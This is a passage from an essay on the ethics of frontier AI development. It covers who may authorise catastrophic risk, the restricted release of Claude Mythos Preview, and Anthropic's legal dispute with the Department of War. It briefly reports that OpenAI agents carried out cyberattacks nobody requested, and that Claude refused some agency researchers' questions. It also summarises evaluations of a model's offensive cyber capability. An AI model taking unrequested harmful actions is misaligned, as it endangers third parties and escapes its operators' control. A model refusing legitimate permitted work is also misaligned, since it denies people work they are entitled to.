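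Amodei's argument is less reassuring about risks that depend on other people's choices. A careful company can't make its competitors careful, although he hopes its example will influence them. His belief that the risks can be small is also not evidence of how small they are now. He supports having independent evaluators inside the company, and they could provide some of the evidence Saunders asks for, but even a long series of tests that found nothing would rank only fourth on Saunders's list.

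Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so the company continues by default. Saunders's demand for overwhelming evidence of net benefit would instead require it to stop unless it had that evidence.

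## Who may take the risk on behalf of everyone

Even if a company had the overwhelming evidence Saunders demands that its programme would do more good than harm, it might still have no right to go ahead. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would help, because the decision belongs to the patient. A catastrophe from frontier AI could kill more than eight billion people, and it is much less clear who may decide for all of them.

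### Authority in war and in business

Aquinas's first condition for a just war is that a sovereign must wage it. To see why this might matter, imagine a billionaire who hires an army and overthrows a murderous dictator in a neighbouring country. His cause is just, and the war may save more people than it kills. But he has exposed two populations to a war that neither chose, and nobody could have dismissed him if he had fought it badly. A government at least claims to act for the people it takes to war, and in a democracy they can vote it out.

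On Lazar's view, the billionaire might still act permissibly if every alternative was worse. An AI company could make the same argument, but it would have to show that nobody with better authority could deal with the danger in time.

Companies have some authority to take risks. Shareholders can let directors risk the shareholders' money, and customers can accept a product's dangers for themselves, but neither group can accept a danger on behalf of strangers. The absence of a law against what a company is doing does not give it that authority either, because the legislature may never have considered the question.

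The American government gets its authority from Americans, so its approval of a risk cannot show that people in Kenya have accepted it. A state at war has the same problem with foreign bystanders, who never authorised it to fight. It has to justify endangering them in some other way, and so does anyone who builds frontier AI.

### Consent

The strictest view is that exposing someone to serious danger without her consent wrongs her, even if no harm results. On this view, you may risk your own life on an invention, but if you also risk your neighbour's, he can object however good the odds are. Similarly, if a stranger drugged you in an alley and performed laser surgery on your eyes, you would have a complaint even if you woke up with perfect vision.

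Suppose a laboratory's research may cure a woman's cancer but has a small chance of killing everyone. She can accept that danger for herself, as she might accept an experimental drug, but not on behalf of a healthy student or a farmer who will never be able to afford the cure. If the laboratory needs everyone's consent, it will never get it, since babies can't consent and some adults are sure to refuse.

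This view gives everybody a veto, which is a problem because one nervous neighbour could stop a town from building a power station, and the cancer patient could die because one stranger refused. A defender of the view could apply it only to grave risks, or let people consent through political institutions. The second change is sensible, but we would still have to work out which institutions can consent for whom.

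### Each person's prospects

Under Scanlon's test, an act is permissible if no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it, even if not everyone has actually consented. Contractualists, the philosophers who use this test, compare the objections of individuals. They generally don't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a grave harm to one.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a person's objection by her prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what actually happens to her (*ex post*), as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends an ex ante version. Its appeal is clearest when taking a risk improves everybody's prospects. Suppose a disease kills one child in a hundred, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in a million. If ten million children receive the vaccine, about ten will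 die from it, but every parent had good reason to accept it.

The laboratory's case is harder because people's prospects differ. Suppose its programme has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise raises the patient's chance of surviving the next ten years from 20% to 70%.

| Person | Chance of surviving ten years without the programme | Chance with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer patient who would get the cure | 20% | 69.3% |
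| Healthy student | 99% | 98.0% |
| Farmer who could not get the cure | 96% | 95.0% |

If a risk is permissible only when it improves everyone's prospects, the student and the farmer can both reject this one. But a contractualist who compares the strongest individual objection on each side may permit it. The patient would lose 49 percentage points if the programme stopped, while the student and the farmer each lose only one if it continues. The patient therefore has a far stronger objection than either of them, and the contractualist doesn't add their two objections together.

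That answer is hard to believe. The laboratory would be accepting about 80 million expected deaths to give one patient an even chance of rescue. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the student has a stronger claim not to be endangered than the patient has to be saved. Another is to give weight to the number of people affected after all, at least when the difference is this large.

Whether the student gains also depends on how far ahead we look, because she may need the cure when she is older. Suppose the cure would raise her chance of reaching 80 from 60% to 62%. After allowing for the 1% risk, her chance is 61.4%, so she gains from the programme. But if a slower programme would deliver the same cure a few years later with a risk of only 0.1%, her chance would be 61.9%, and she could reasonably reject the faster one. The patient can't wait that long. The farmer gains from neither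 programme unless somebody makes sure he can get the cure, which the laboratory usually can't do.

Suikkanen reports two general problems with ex ante views. They give weight to irrelevant information about people's identities, and they support some objectionable rules. For example, a treatment that will kill one unknown person in a million could be acceptable on such a view, but become unacceptable once we learn that the victim will be Ann, although one person dies either way. And few people would accept a rule that let hospitals choose healthy people by lot and use their organs to save several others, even though it might improve everyone's prospects.

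### The complaints of people who are harmed

Scanlon himself reasoned ex post. On this approach, telling the farmer that his odds were good does not answer his complaint. If the catastrophe happens, he dies for a cure he was never going to get. The patient also has a serious complaint if the programme stops and she dies, but the laboratory would only have failed to save her, whereas it would have killed the farmer. Most people would think that gives him the stronger complaint.

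The ex post approach is easier to use for roads than for AI. A country's roads kill a fairly predictable number of people each year, so planners know that somebody will have a complaint. An AI catastrophe on this scale would either happen and kill everyone or not happen. If the laboratory must treat each possible death as certain, it is not allowed to take any risk. If it discounts each death by its probability, it is back to the ex ante approach of judging the risk by people's prospects.

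Suppose instead that the laboratory takes the gamble and wins. Nobody has died, so it is unclear what the student could complain about on a purely ex post view. Suikkanen proposes risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism, which counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. The student could then object to having lived under the threat, even though she survived it. This seems right, because a company that endangered everyone should not escape criticism just because it was lucky. It is hard, though, to decide how much the threat counts by itself.

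### The risks of ordinary life

People drive cars, fly aeroplanes over towns and run chemical plants without asking everyone they endanger, so an AI developer could reasonably ask why its own work needs special permission. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they allow ex post objections, they will struggle to justify the risks of most public policy. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

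Everyday risks can be justified partly because most of them are reciprocal. Drivers endanger one another, and people who don't drive still eat food that arrived by lorry. The law also limits what drivers may do, and insurers compensate people who are injured. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, people often think such risks are justified only if victims are compensated, but ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims are owed it. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

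No one could learn from the mistake either, the way engineers learn from a plane crash. Nobody can move away from a danger to the whole world, as someone who fears a chemical plant sometimes can. The builders can't escape it either, but that doesn't give them permission to create it.

These differences apply only to the most serious risks. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a hacker uses a model to rob a bank, the victims can sue the developer, regulators can fine it, and it can correct the fault. A company can take risks like these under ordinary law, as other manufacturers do. It needs wider authority when a mistake could kill people everywhere and nobody could undo it.

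### Whether building AGI is an act of aggression

Some people argue that deploying AGI would be an act of aggression even if it were aligned. An aligned system would do what its owner wanted, so the owner could reshape everybody's life to suit one set of values. Many people would object to a world without work, and some would object to a world without death. In a supporting thought experiment, a developer about to switch on an aligned AGI must first face everyone on Earth, one by one. Each person hears what the system will do and may shoot the developer to prevent it, without being punished. Someone would probably kill the developer before the hundredth person's turn. Frightened states could react similarly, by bombing data centres.

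One reply is that industrialisation would also count as aggression. Factories and railways changed the lives of people who had never agreed to them, but treating their builders as aggressors might well have done more harm than good. A liberal society lets people build and sell inventions as long as they obey the law. If one company built an AGI that served only itself, another could sell one that served its customers, and customers would prefer it. Calling technical progress aggression is also dangerous, because any country could then use a rival's inventions as a pretext for war.

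Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. The comparison with industrialisation is fair if many developers sell systems of similar ability. But if one developer could suddenly become too powerful for anyone to resist, other developers' products would not protect anyone. People who reject the charge of aggression can still want AGI to arrive more slowly.

"Aggression" is a fair word for a plan to dominate other countries, but it fits poorly when a developer sells a medical model to anyone who wants it, even if the sale is reckless. The word matters because the ethics of war permits force against an aggressor. A reckless developer endangers people without their permission, which is a good reason to stop it by law but doesn't entitle another state to attack it.

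### Company boards and outside evaluators

In practice, companies make most of these decisions themselves. When Saunders worked at OpenAI, the chief executive mainly decided whether a system was safe enough to release. A Safety Advisory Group advised him, but he could overrule it, and it was unclear whether anyone outside the company would be involved. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days. Saunders lost trust in both the company's leaders and the board's ability to govern.

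He also describes agreements under which departing OpenAI employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. He points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the advisory group and then used such an agreement to stop that person from warning the public. The company took steps to withdraw the agreements after they became public and it came under pressure.

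At a minimum, Saunders wants somebody without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. He would not rely only on people with a lot of money or power at stake, or even on those who have worked hard to make a system safe, because they find it difficult to think critically about how it might fail. A trust whose members own no shares could remove the financial conflict and make the decision more careful. But it would not give the company authority over strangers, because people outside the company didn't choose the trustees and can't dismiss them.

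Outside evaluators can tell the public how dangerous a model is, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept the risk on everyone's behalf either. In the same way, an engineer can report that a bridge has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing, but she isn't entitled to decide that other people should cross it. The evaluators' reports are still essential, because people can't accept a risk they don't know about.

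### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control:

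- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and prevents them from gaining unintended access to computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

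These precautions are useful because a director who has read an auditor's warning can no longer claim ignorance, and because the accord applies the same four layers to six competitors. But every layer concerns whether a company's controls work, and none gives outsiders a say in how much danger is acceptable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves.

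The accord is also voluntary. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Trump called it morally binding and described the approach as companies policing themselves. It could still have some legal effect, because voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). That might help someone who sues a careless developer after an accident, but it would not help after a catastrophe that left no courts.

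Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees, the most independent part of each company's own oversight, have the weakest deadline. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have them meet by that date.

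### National law

An elected legislature has a better claim to authority than any company, because it debates in public and voters can replace its members. Some American states already require developers to disclose their safety procedures. People can learn about a risk from these disclosures, but they don't gain the power to refuse it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model that independent tests found too dangerous.

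In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before their release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the system's rules from the public, which displeased smaller laboratories. Some secrecy is reasonable, since nobody should publish instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. But citizens who can't read the rules can't know how much danger officials have accepted on their behalf, or vote against those officials for accepting too much.

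Saunders makes a similar complaint about the Manhattan Project, which the government mostly hid from Congress. He thinks officials need an extremely strong reason to keep a legislature uninformed. They should be able to point to a specific threat that current intelligence supports, not just a general fear that information might reach an enemy.

The government has also promised some consultation. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Crowell & Moring say it will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies. But its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, so people who think the country should slow down may be consulted only on how it should lead.

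Even in an open vote, a narrow majority is a weak basis for taking a risk of extinction. We usually accept losing a vote partly because we can try to reverse the result later, and a minority that loses this one may never get that chance. A legislature could require a larger majority for such decisions, as many constitutions do for amendments.

### Public opinion and international agreement

Saunders thinks governments should ideally measure public opinion rather than assume they already represent it, especially when there has been no public debate. The answers would depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Someone might say yes to "Should companies develop AI that could cure cancer?" and no to "May a company take a 1% chance of killing you and your family in order to cure cancer sooner?" A fair survey would state the risk and the benefit together, say who would benefit, and offer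 waiting as an option. It would also have to include people in poor countries.

A survey can't by itself authorise a developer to take a risk, because the people who answer it can't bind everyone else. But it can undermine the developer's claim that the public wants it to take that risk.

International agreement suits a global danger best, because it could include governments that have no frontier companies but whose citizens could die. A treaty between the United States and China would restrain the leading developers, but those two countries have only about a fifth of the world's population. A treaty with more countries would still be imperfect, because a dictator's signature is poor evidence that his people accept a risk, but it would give some representation to far more of the people in danger than any single government could.

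Such a treaty could take years, and Saunders accepts that a decision-maker may have to stop seeking wider authority when doing so would take too long, reveal secrets to an enemy, or add little legitimacy. He also suggests asking people about hypothetical situations in advance, which avoids much of the delay and the need for secrecy. Governments could ask their legislatures, their citizens and other countries what risk they would accept from a model that could design both vaccines and viruses, before any company has one ready to sell.

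## Judging a deployment by its aim

When a company starts training a frontier model, it can't know everything people will do with it, so it can describe its aim only in broad terms such as defence or medicine. By the time it considers a release, it has tested the model and can choose the users, purposes and limits. Suppose it lets a maker of hospital software use the model to look for flaws in that software. Outsiders can then ask questions that would be too precise to ask about a whole development programme, such as whether the model is good at the task, whether a less dangerous model would do, and when access should end.

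### Four questions about a release

Judges who apply proportionality analysis consider one measure and one aim at a time, which also works well for a release. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered the government's decision in March 2022 to freeze Eugene Shvidler's assets to put pressure on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Using four questions from an earlier case, the judges asked whether the aim was important enough, whether the measure was rationally connected to it, whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure, and whether the measure struck a fair balance between the person's rights and the community's interests.

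The second question is usually easy to satisfy, because a government only has to show that its measure logically furthers the aim, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). In Shvidler's case the judges disagreed about how direct the connection must be. Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* reports that the majority allowed an aim of vital national importance to justify a measure that advanced it only indirectly. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the government had offered only "armchair theories" about how sanctions on Shvidler would help. His stricter approach suits AI better, because developers tend to cite aims of the greatest importance and also hold most of the evidence about whether a release serves those aims.

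On the third question, a less intrusive measure doesn't have to work quite as well as the one the government chose. vLex's *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* reproduces Lord Reed's wording that the alternative must not unacceptably compromise the aim.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, contains a similar criterion in paragraphs 25 and 26. Nothing done in the life cycle of an AI system should exceed what is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. The method should also be proportionate to that aim, fit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis. The Recommendation says that the use of AI must not violate human rights and has no separate balancing step, so even a large benefit could not excuse a violation. It is voluntary, but it addresses companies as well as governments and counts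 research and development as part of the life cycle.

Courts designed their test to protect people whose rights a government limits. When a company releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, the people who need protection are those an attacker might use it to harm, and most of them have no dealings with the company.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and shared it through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4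 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

The deployment's stated purpose was to secure the world's most critical software before anyone could use similar models to attack it. Protecting people from attack is a legitimate aim. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

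The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation.

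The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The results are still good evidence of a danger to small organisations with weak security, such as a town council or a rural clinic. None of the launch partners resembles a rural clinic, but Anthropic could answer that the clinic runs software written by Microsoft or volunteers, so the best way to protect the clinic is to fix that software at the source.

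### What defenders gained

By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, by their own rating, in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model.

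Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published what became of the results:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged a possible flaw | 23,019 |
| Mythos Preview rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers checked one of these serious ratings | 1,752 |
| Reviewers found that the flaw was real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
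| Anthropic reported a high or critical flaw to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that Anthropic sent without review because maintainers asked for them directly. Several other maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

Finding a flaw protects no one until it is repaired, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. The number of repairs is therefore the best measure of whether the release serves its aim. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed the project since it began. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger after nearly five months. Anthropic said it had found 26,153 flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's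 own dashboard put the number at 421. Garrity also compared severity ratings and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

Garrity's percentages make the project look worse than it is, because most of the 26,153 are unreviewed findings, many of them minor, and the ledger appears to leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. But the open-source figures are poor even by Anthropic's higher count. In May, Anthropic estimated that its scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If maintainers fix 421 flaws every five months, they will need almost four years to finish, even if all of those flaws are serious. The pace should improve as they automate the work, but Anthropic expects other companies to have similar models "soon".

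There is therefore good evidence that the release serves its aim for large companies that can repair their own code. For open-source software, this will remain partly a theory until more repairs arrive.

### Whether a safer release would have worked

One alternative for Anthropic was to sell Claude Mythos to everyone, which would have given it to attackers on the same day as defenders. In the post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that the industry needed time to prepare. Restricting access was clearly less harmful than a general release.

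It is less obvious that Anthropic needed a restricted release when the alternative is sharing nothing. Anthropic could have kept the model in-house, scanned important software itself and reported what it found. This would have left fewer copies of the access details to steal and fewer employees to watch. But it would probably have compromised the aim too much, because Anthropic's staff don't know a bank's systems as well as the bank's own engineers do, and the open-source results show that repairs arrive slowly when one organisation finds the flaws and another has to fix them.

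Defenders could also have relied on weaker models that were already public. Anthropic built one of these, Claude Opus 4.7, into a security tool for business customers, who used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks. That was far more than the recorded repairs from the open-source scan with Mythos Preview, mainly because the customers were fixing their own code. Many defenders evidently didn't need Mythos Preview, the most dangerous model, which was necessary only for flaws that public models would miss.

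Mozilla's results suggest that there are many such flaws, but Garrity recounts that the model reported five in curl, a widely used program maintained by Daniel Stenberg, and only one was a real vulnerability. These results are compatible, because curl may contain fewer flaws than Mozilla's software. They suggest that Anthropic should ask each new applicant what it has already found with public models. Every additional partner adds some risk of theft or misuse, so the reasons for including the first 50 don't automatically justify adding the next 150.

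The balance between benefits and burdens also seems to favour the restricted release. People who have never heard of Glasswing benefit when Mozilla repairs Firefox, and they bear less risk than they would if anybody could buy the model. The burden falls mainly on volunteer maintainers and on organisations that Anthropic didn't select, which will be exposed when similar models become common. The $4 million in donations is small beside the $100 million in credits for finding more flaws, even though there are too few people to fix them. Moving some of the $100 million to maintainers would make the balance fairer and serve the aim better.

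### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided access differently. On 1 September 2026 it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model more widely. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

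Anthropic withheld the whole of Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI withheld only some of what Astra can do. OpenAI's approach passes the third step more easily in one way, because a doctor or a mathematician can use the model for work that endangers nobody. But it also relies more on safeguards. An attacker without access to Mythos Preview has to break into a partner's account or steal the model, while one with an ordinary Astra subscription is already using a model with the dangerous ability and only has to defeat the safeguards that make it refuse. Which approach is less harmful therefore depends on how well those safeguards work, and Anthropic judged in May that no company's safeguards were good enough for a model like Mythos.

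Neither approach deals with harm that no user intends. In July, for example, OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that no one had requested. Choosing trustworthy users reduces misuse, but developers also have to limit what a model can access and do, even when a trustworthy person is using it.

### Sharing a capability and building it

Even if the restricted release of Mythos Preview passes all four steps, that doesn't show that Anthropic was right to build the model. Anthropic decided to share the model when it already existed, and defenders were safer with access than without it. The decision to train it has to be compared with a world in which Anthropic hadn't done so. Similarly, a chemist who accidentally makes a new poison should send samples to the people who develop antidotes, but sending them doesn't show that the original experiment was worth the risk.

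Anthropic says that the model's strength in security is a "direct result" of its general skill at writing and changing software. If so, the company trained the model to program better, and this also made it better at finding flaws. The benefits of better programming would then have to justify the training, and the danger of attacks would count as a foreseen side effect. Defence wasn't the main purpose of the training, though it explains why Anthropic later chose these users.

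The best reply is that other companies would soon have built such a model anyway, so it was better for the first to belong to a company that would give it to defenders. This is the replacement argument again, and it needs the same evidence about rivals. Another problem is that a successful restricted release can make the next dangerous model easier to justify, because the company can promise to restrict that one too. If each release leaves maintainers with more flaws than they can repair, that promise becomes less valuable every time.

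A defensive aim could help justify training if the developer committed to that aim beforehand. It might publish the level of ability that defenders need, the organisations that would receive the model, and the number of repairs they could handle. UNESCO's criterion would support this, since it applies to development as well as use. The commitment would give the developer a reason to stop training once the model was good enough for the repairs.

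### Objections to selective access

A head start that soon expires can still be useful if defenders spend the time securing their systems. Anthropic accepts that the head start will expire, which is why the project exists. The objection that it is worth little because it is short would succeed only if defenders couldn't do enough in the time available, which is a real worry for open-source software.

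The plan for ending the restriction is weaker. Anthropic says it will make models of this class generally available once it has much stronger safeguards. That condition addresses the danger from its own models, but not whether a clinic's software is ready for a competitor's model with worse safeguards, or for one that anyone can download. If the aim is to protect critical software, the number of unfixed flaws should also affect when Anthropic widens access and to whom.

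Selected users may gain a private advantage too. Two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a smaller competitor without access could lose customers to them. All eleven outside launch partners are based in the United States, although software made elsewhere also runs hospitals and power grids. UNESCO says the most technologically advanced countries owe solidarity to the least advanced.

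Anthropic can reply that it chose companies whose products billions of people use, so protecting them benefits far more people than their shareholders. That is a good reason to include Microsoft, but it does not explain why a private company should draw up the list alone. Anthropic could address much of this objection by publishing its criteria, or by using a selection panel with members from outside the company and outside the United States. Partners could also agree to share what they learn with competitors within a fixed time, and Anthropic has already said it will share its own lessons with the industry.

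Finally, limiting access to a model benefits its seller, because a model that is too dangerous to sell sounds very good. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move". He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that almost none of the flaws have been patched and that Anthropic won't release the details. Anthropic also charges partners whose credits have run out $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

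If the release is sufficiently justified, good publicity doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic also gave up some sales by keeping the model off the market. Schneier's complaint about evidence is more serious, because outsiders can't apply the second or fourth step without checking the benefits. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to totals, such as how many of the ten thousand flaws partners have fixed, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic's ledger and dashboard disagree. An auditor could check the totals and the discrepancy without revealing any flaws.

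### Limits on a government customer

A developer can also restrict what customers do with a model it has already sold them. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, began over two such limits, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms did allow analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations.

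In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions and kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions. Amodei refused, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

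#### The reasons on each side

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This is a claim about current technology, so tests could confirm or refute it, and a better model might remove the objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials who may lawfully look through one person's public posts might use AI to do the same for every citizen, and more reliable models would make that problem worse.

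The government's best argument is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued this in a brief described in its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The institute said that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Hegseth likewise told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a later interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained that Anthropic's terms also excluded battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two in Judge Lin's account.

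An army has good reason not to depend on a tool that might refuse an order during a battle, but that is a reason to buy a different tool. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Amodei offered several times to help it move to another supplier. Declining to take part in something is different from governing it, and Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors to choose from.

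UNESCO's Recommendation supports both of Anthropic's limits. It rejects mass surveillance and says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. But its position on surveillance covers everyone, whereas Anthropic's limit protected only Americans. A Canadian whose messages an American agency collects has as much reason to object as an American does. If the moral argument is about what AI makes possible, Anthropic needs a separate reason for protecting only Americans.

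The limits were also hard to enforce. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see how the department used its model or block a forbidden use, so citizens had to rely on the department to keep its word. In an emergency, the department could have ignored the contract, although it might still have worried that Anthropic's training would make the model refuse.

#### The designation and the two rulings

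On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic challenged the determination in two courts.

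In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Judge Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because officials had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the model and kept negotiating with it after the ban. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

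The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. They decided it was, because Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency and because lives could be lost if it refused during an operation. They also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said one potential operation would break its terms, though Amodei had said in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

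The majority did not require a bad motive, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did. Judge Lin had found that the agency involved in the refusals was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges also based the ruling on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They thought this was enough, even though the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery.

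A decision that is reasonable in law can still fail the four-step test. The department had a legitimate aim, to have AI that works when soldiers need it, and excluding a model that might refuse is rationally connected to that aim. But the designation fails the third step, because the department could have ended its own contract or barred Claude only from systems where a refusal would endanger an operation. Instead, Hegseth's original order stopped contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. Michael replies that the department's suppliers build weapons, so a tool they can't use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. That is a reason for a missile maker to use something else for missiles, but not to stop it from using Claude for its payroll.

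The balancing step also requires judges to include everyone whose interests are at stake. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the military's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That comparison leaves out the people the department might watch and the effect on other developers. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise of safety if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Their argument also applies to defensive releases, because a model reserved for defenders is useful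 for protection only if its maker can refuse other uses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands unless the full court reverses this ruling too. On 20 November, Michael said the department was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work, though he had earlier treated Mythos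 as a separate, government-wide matter because it can find and repair flaws.

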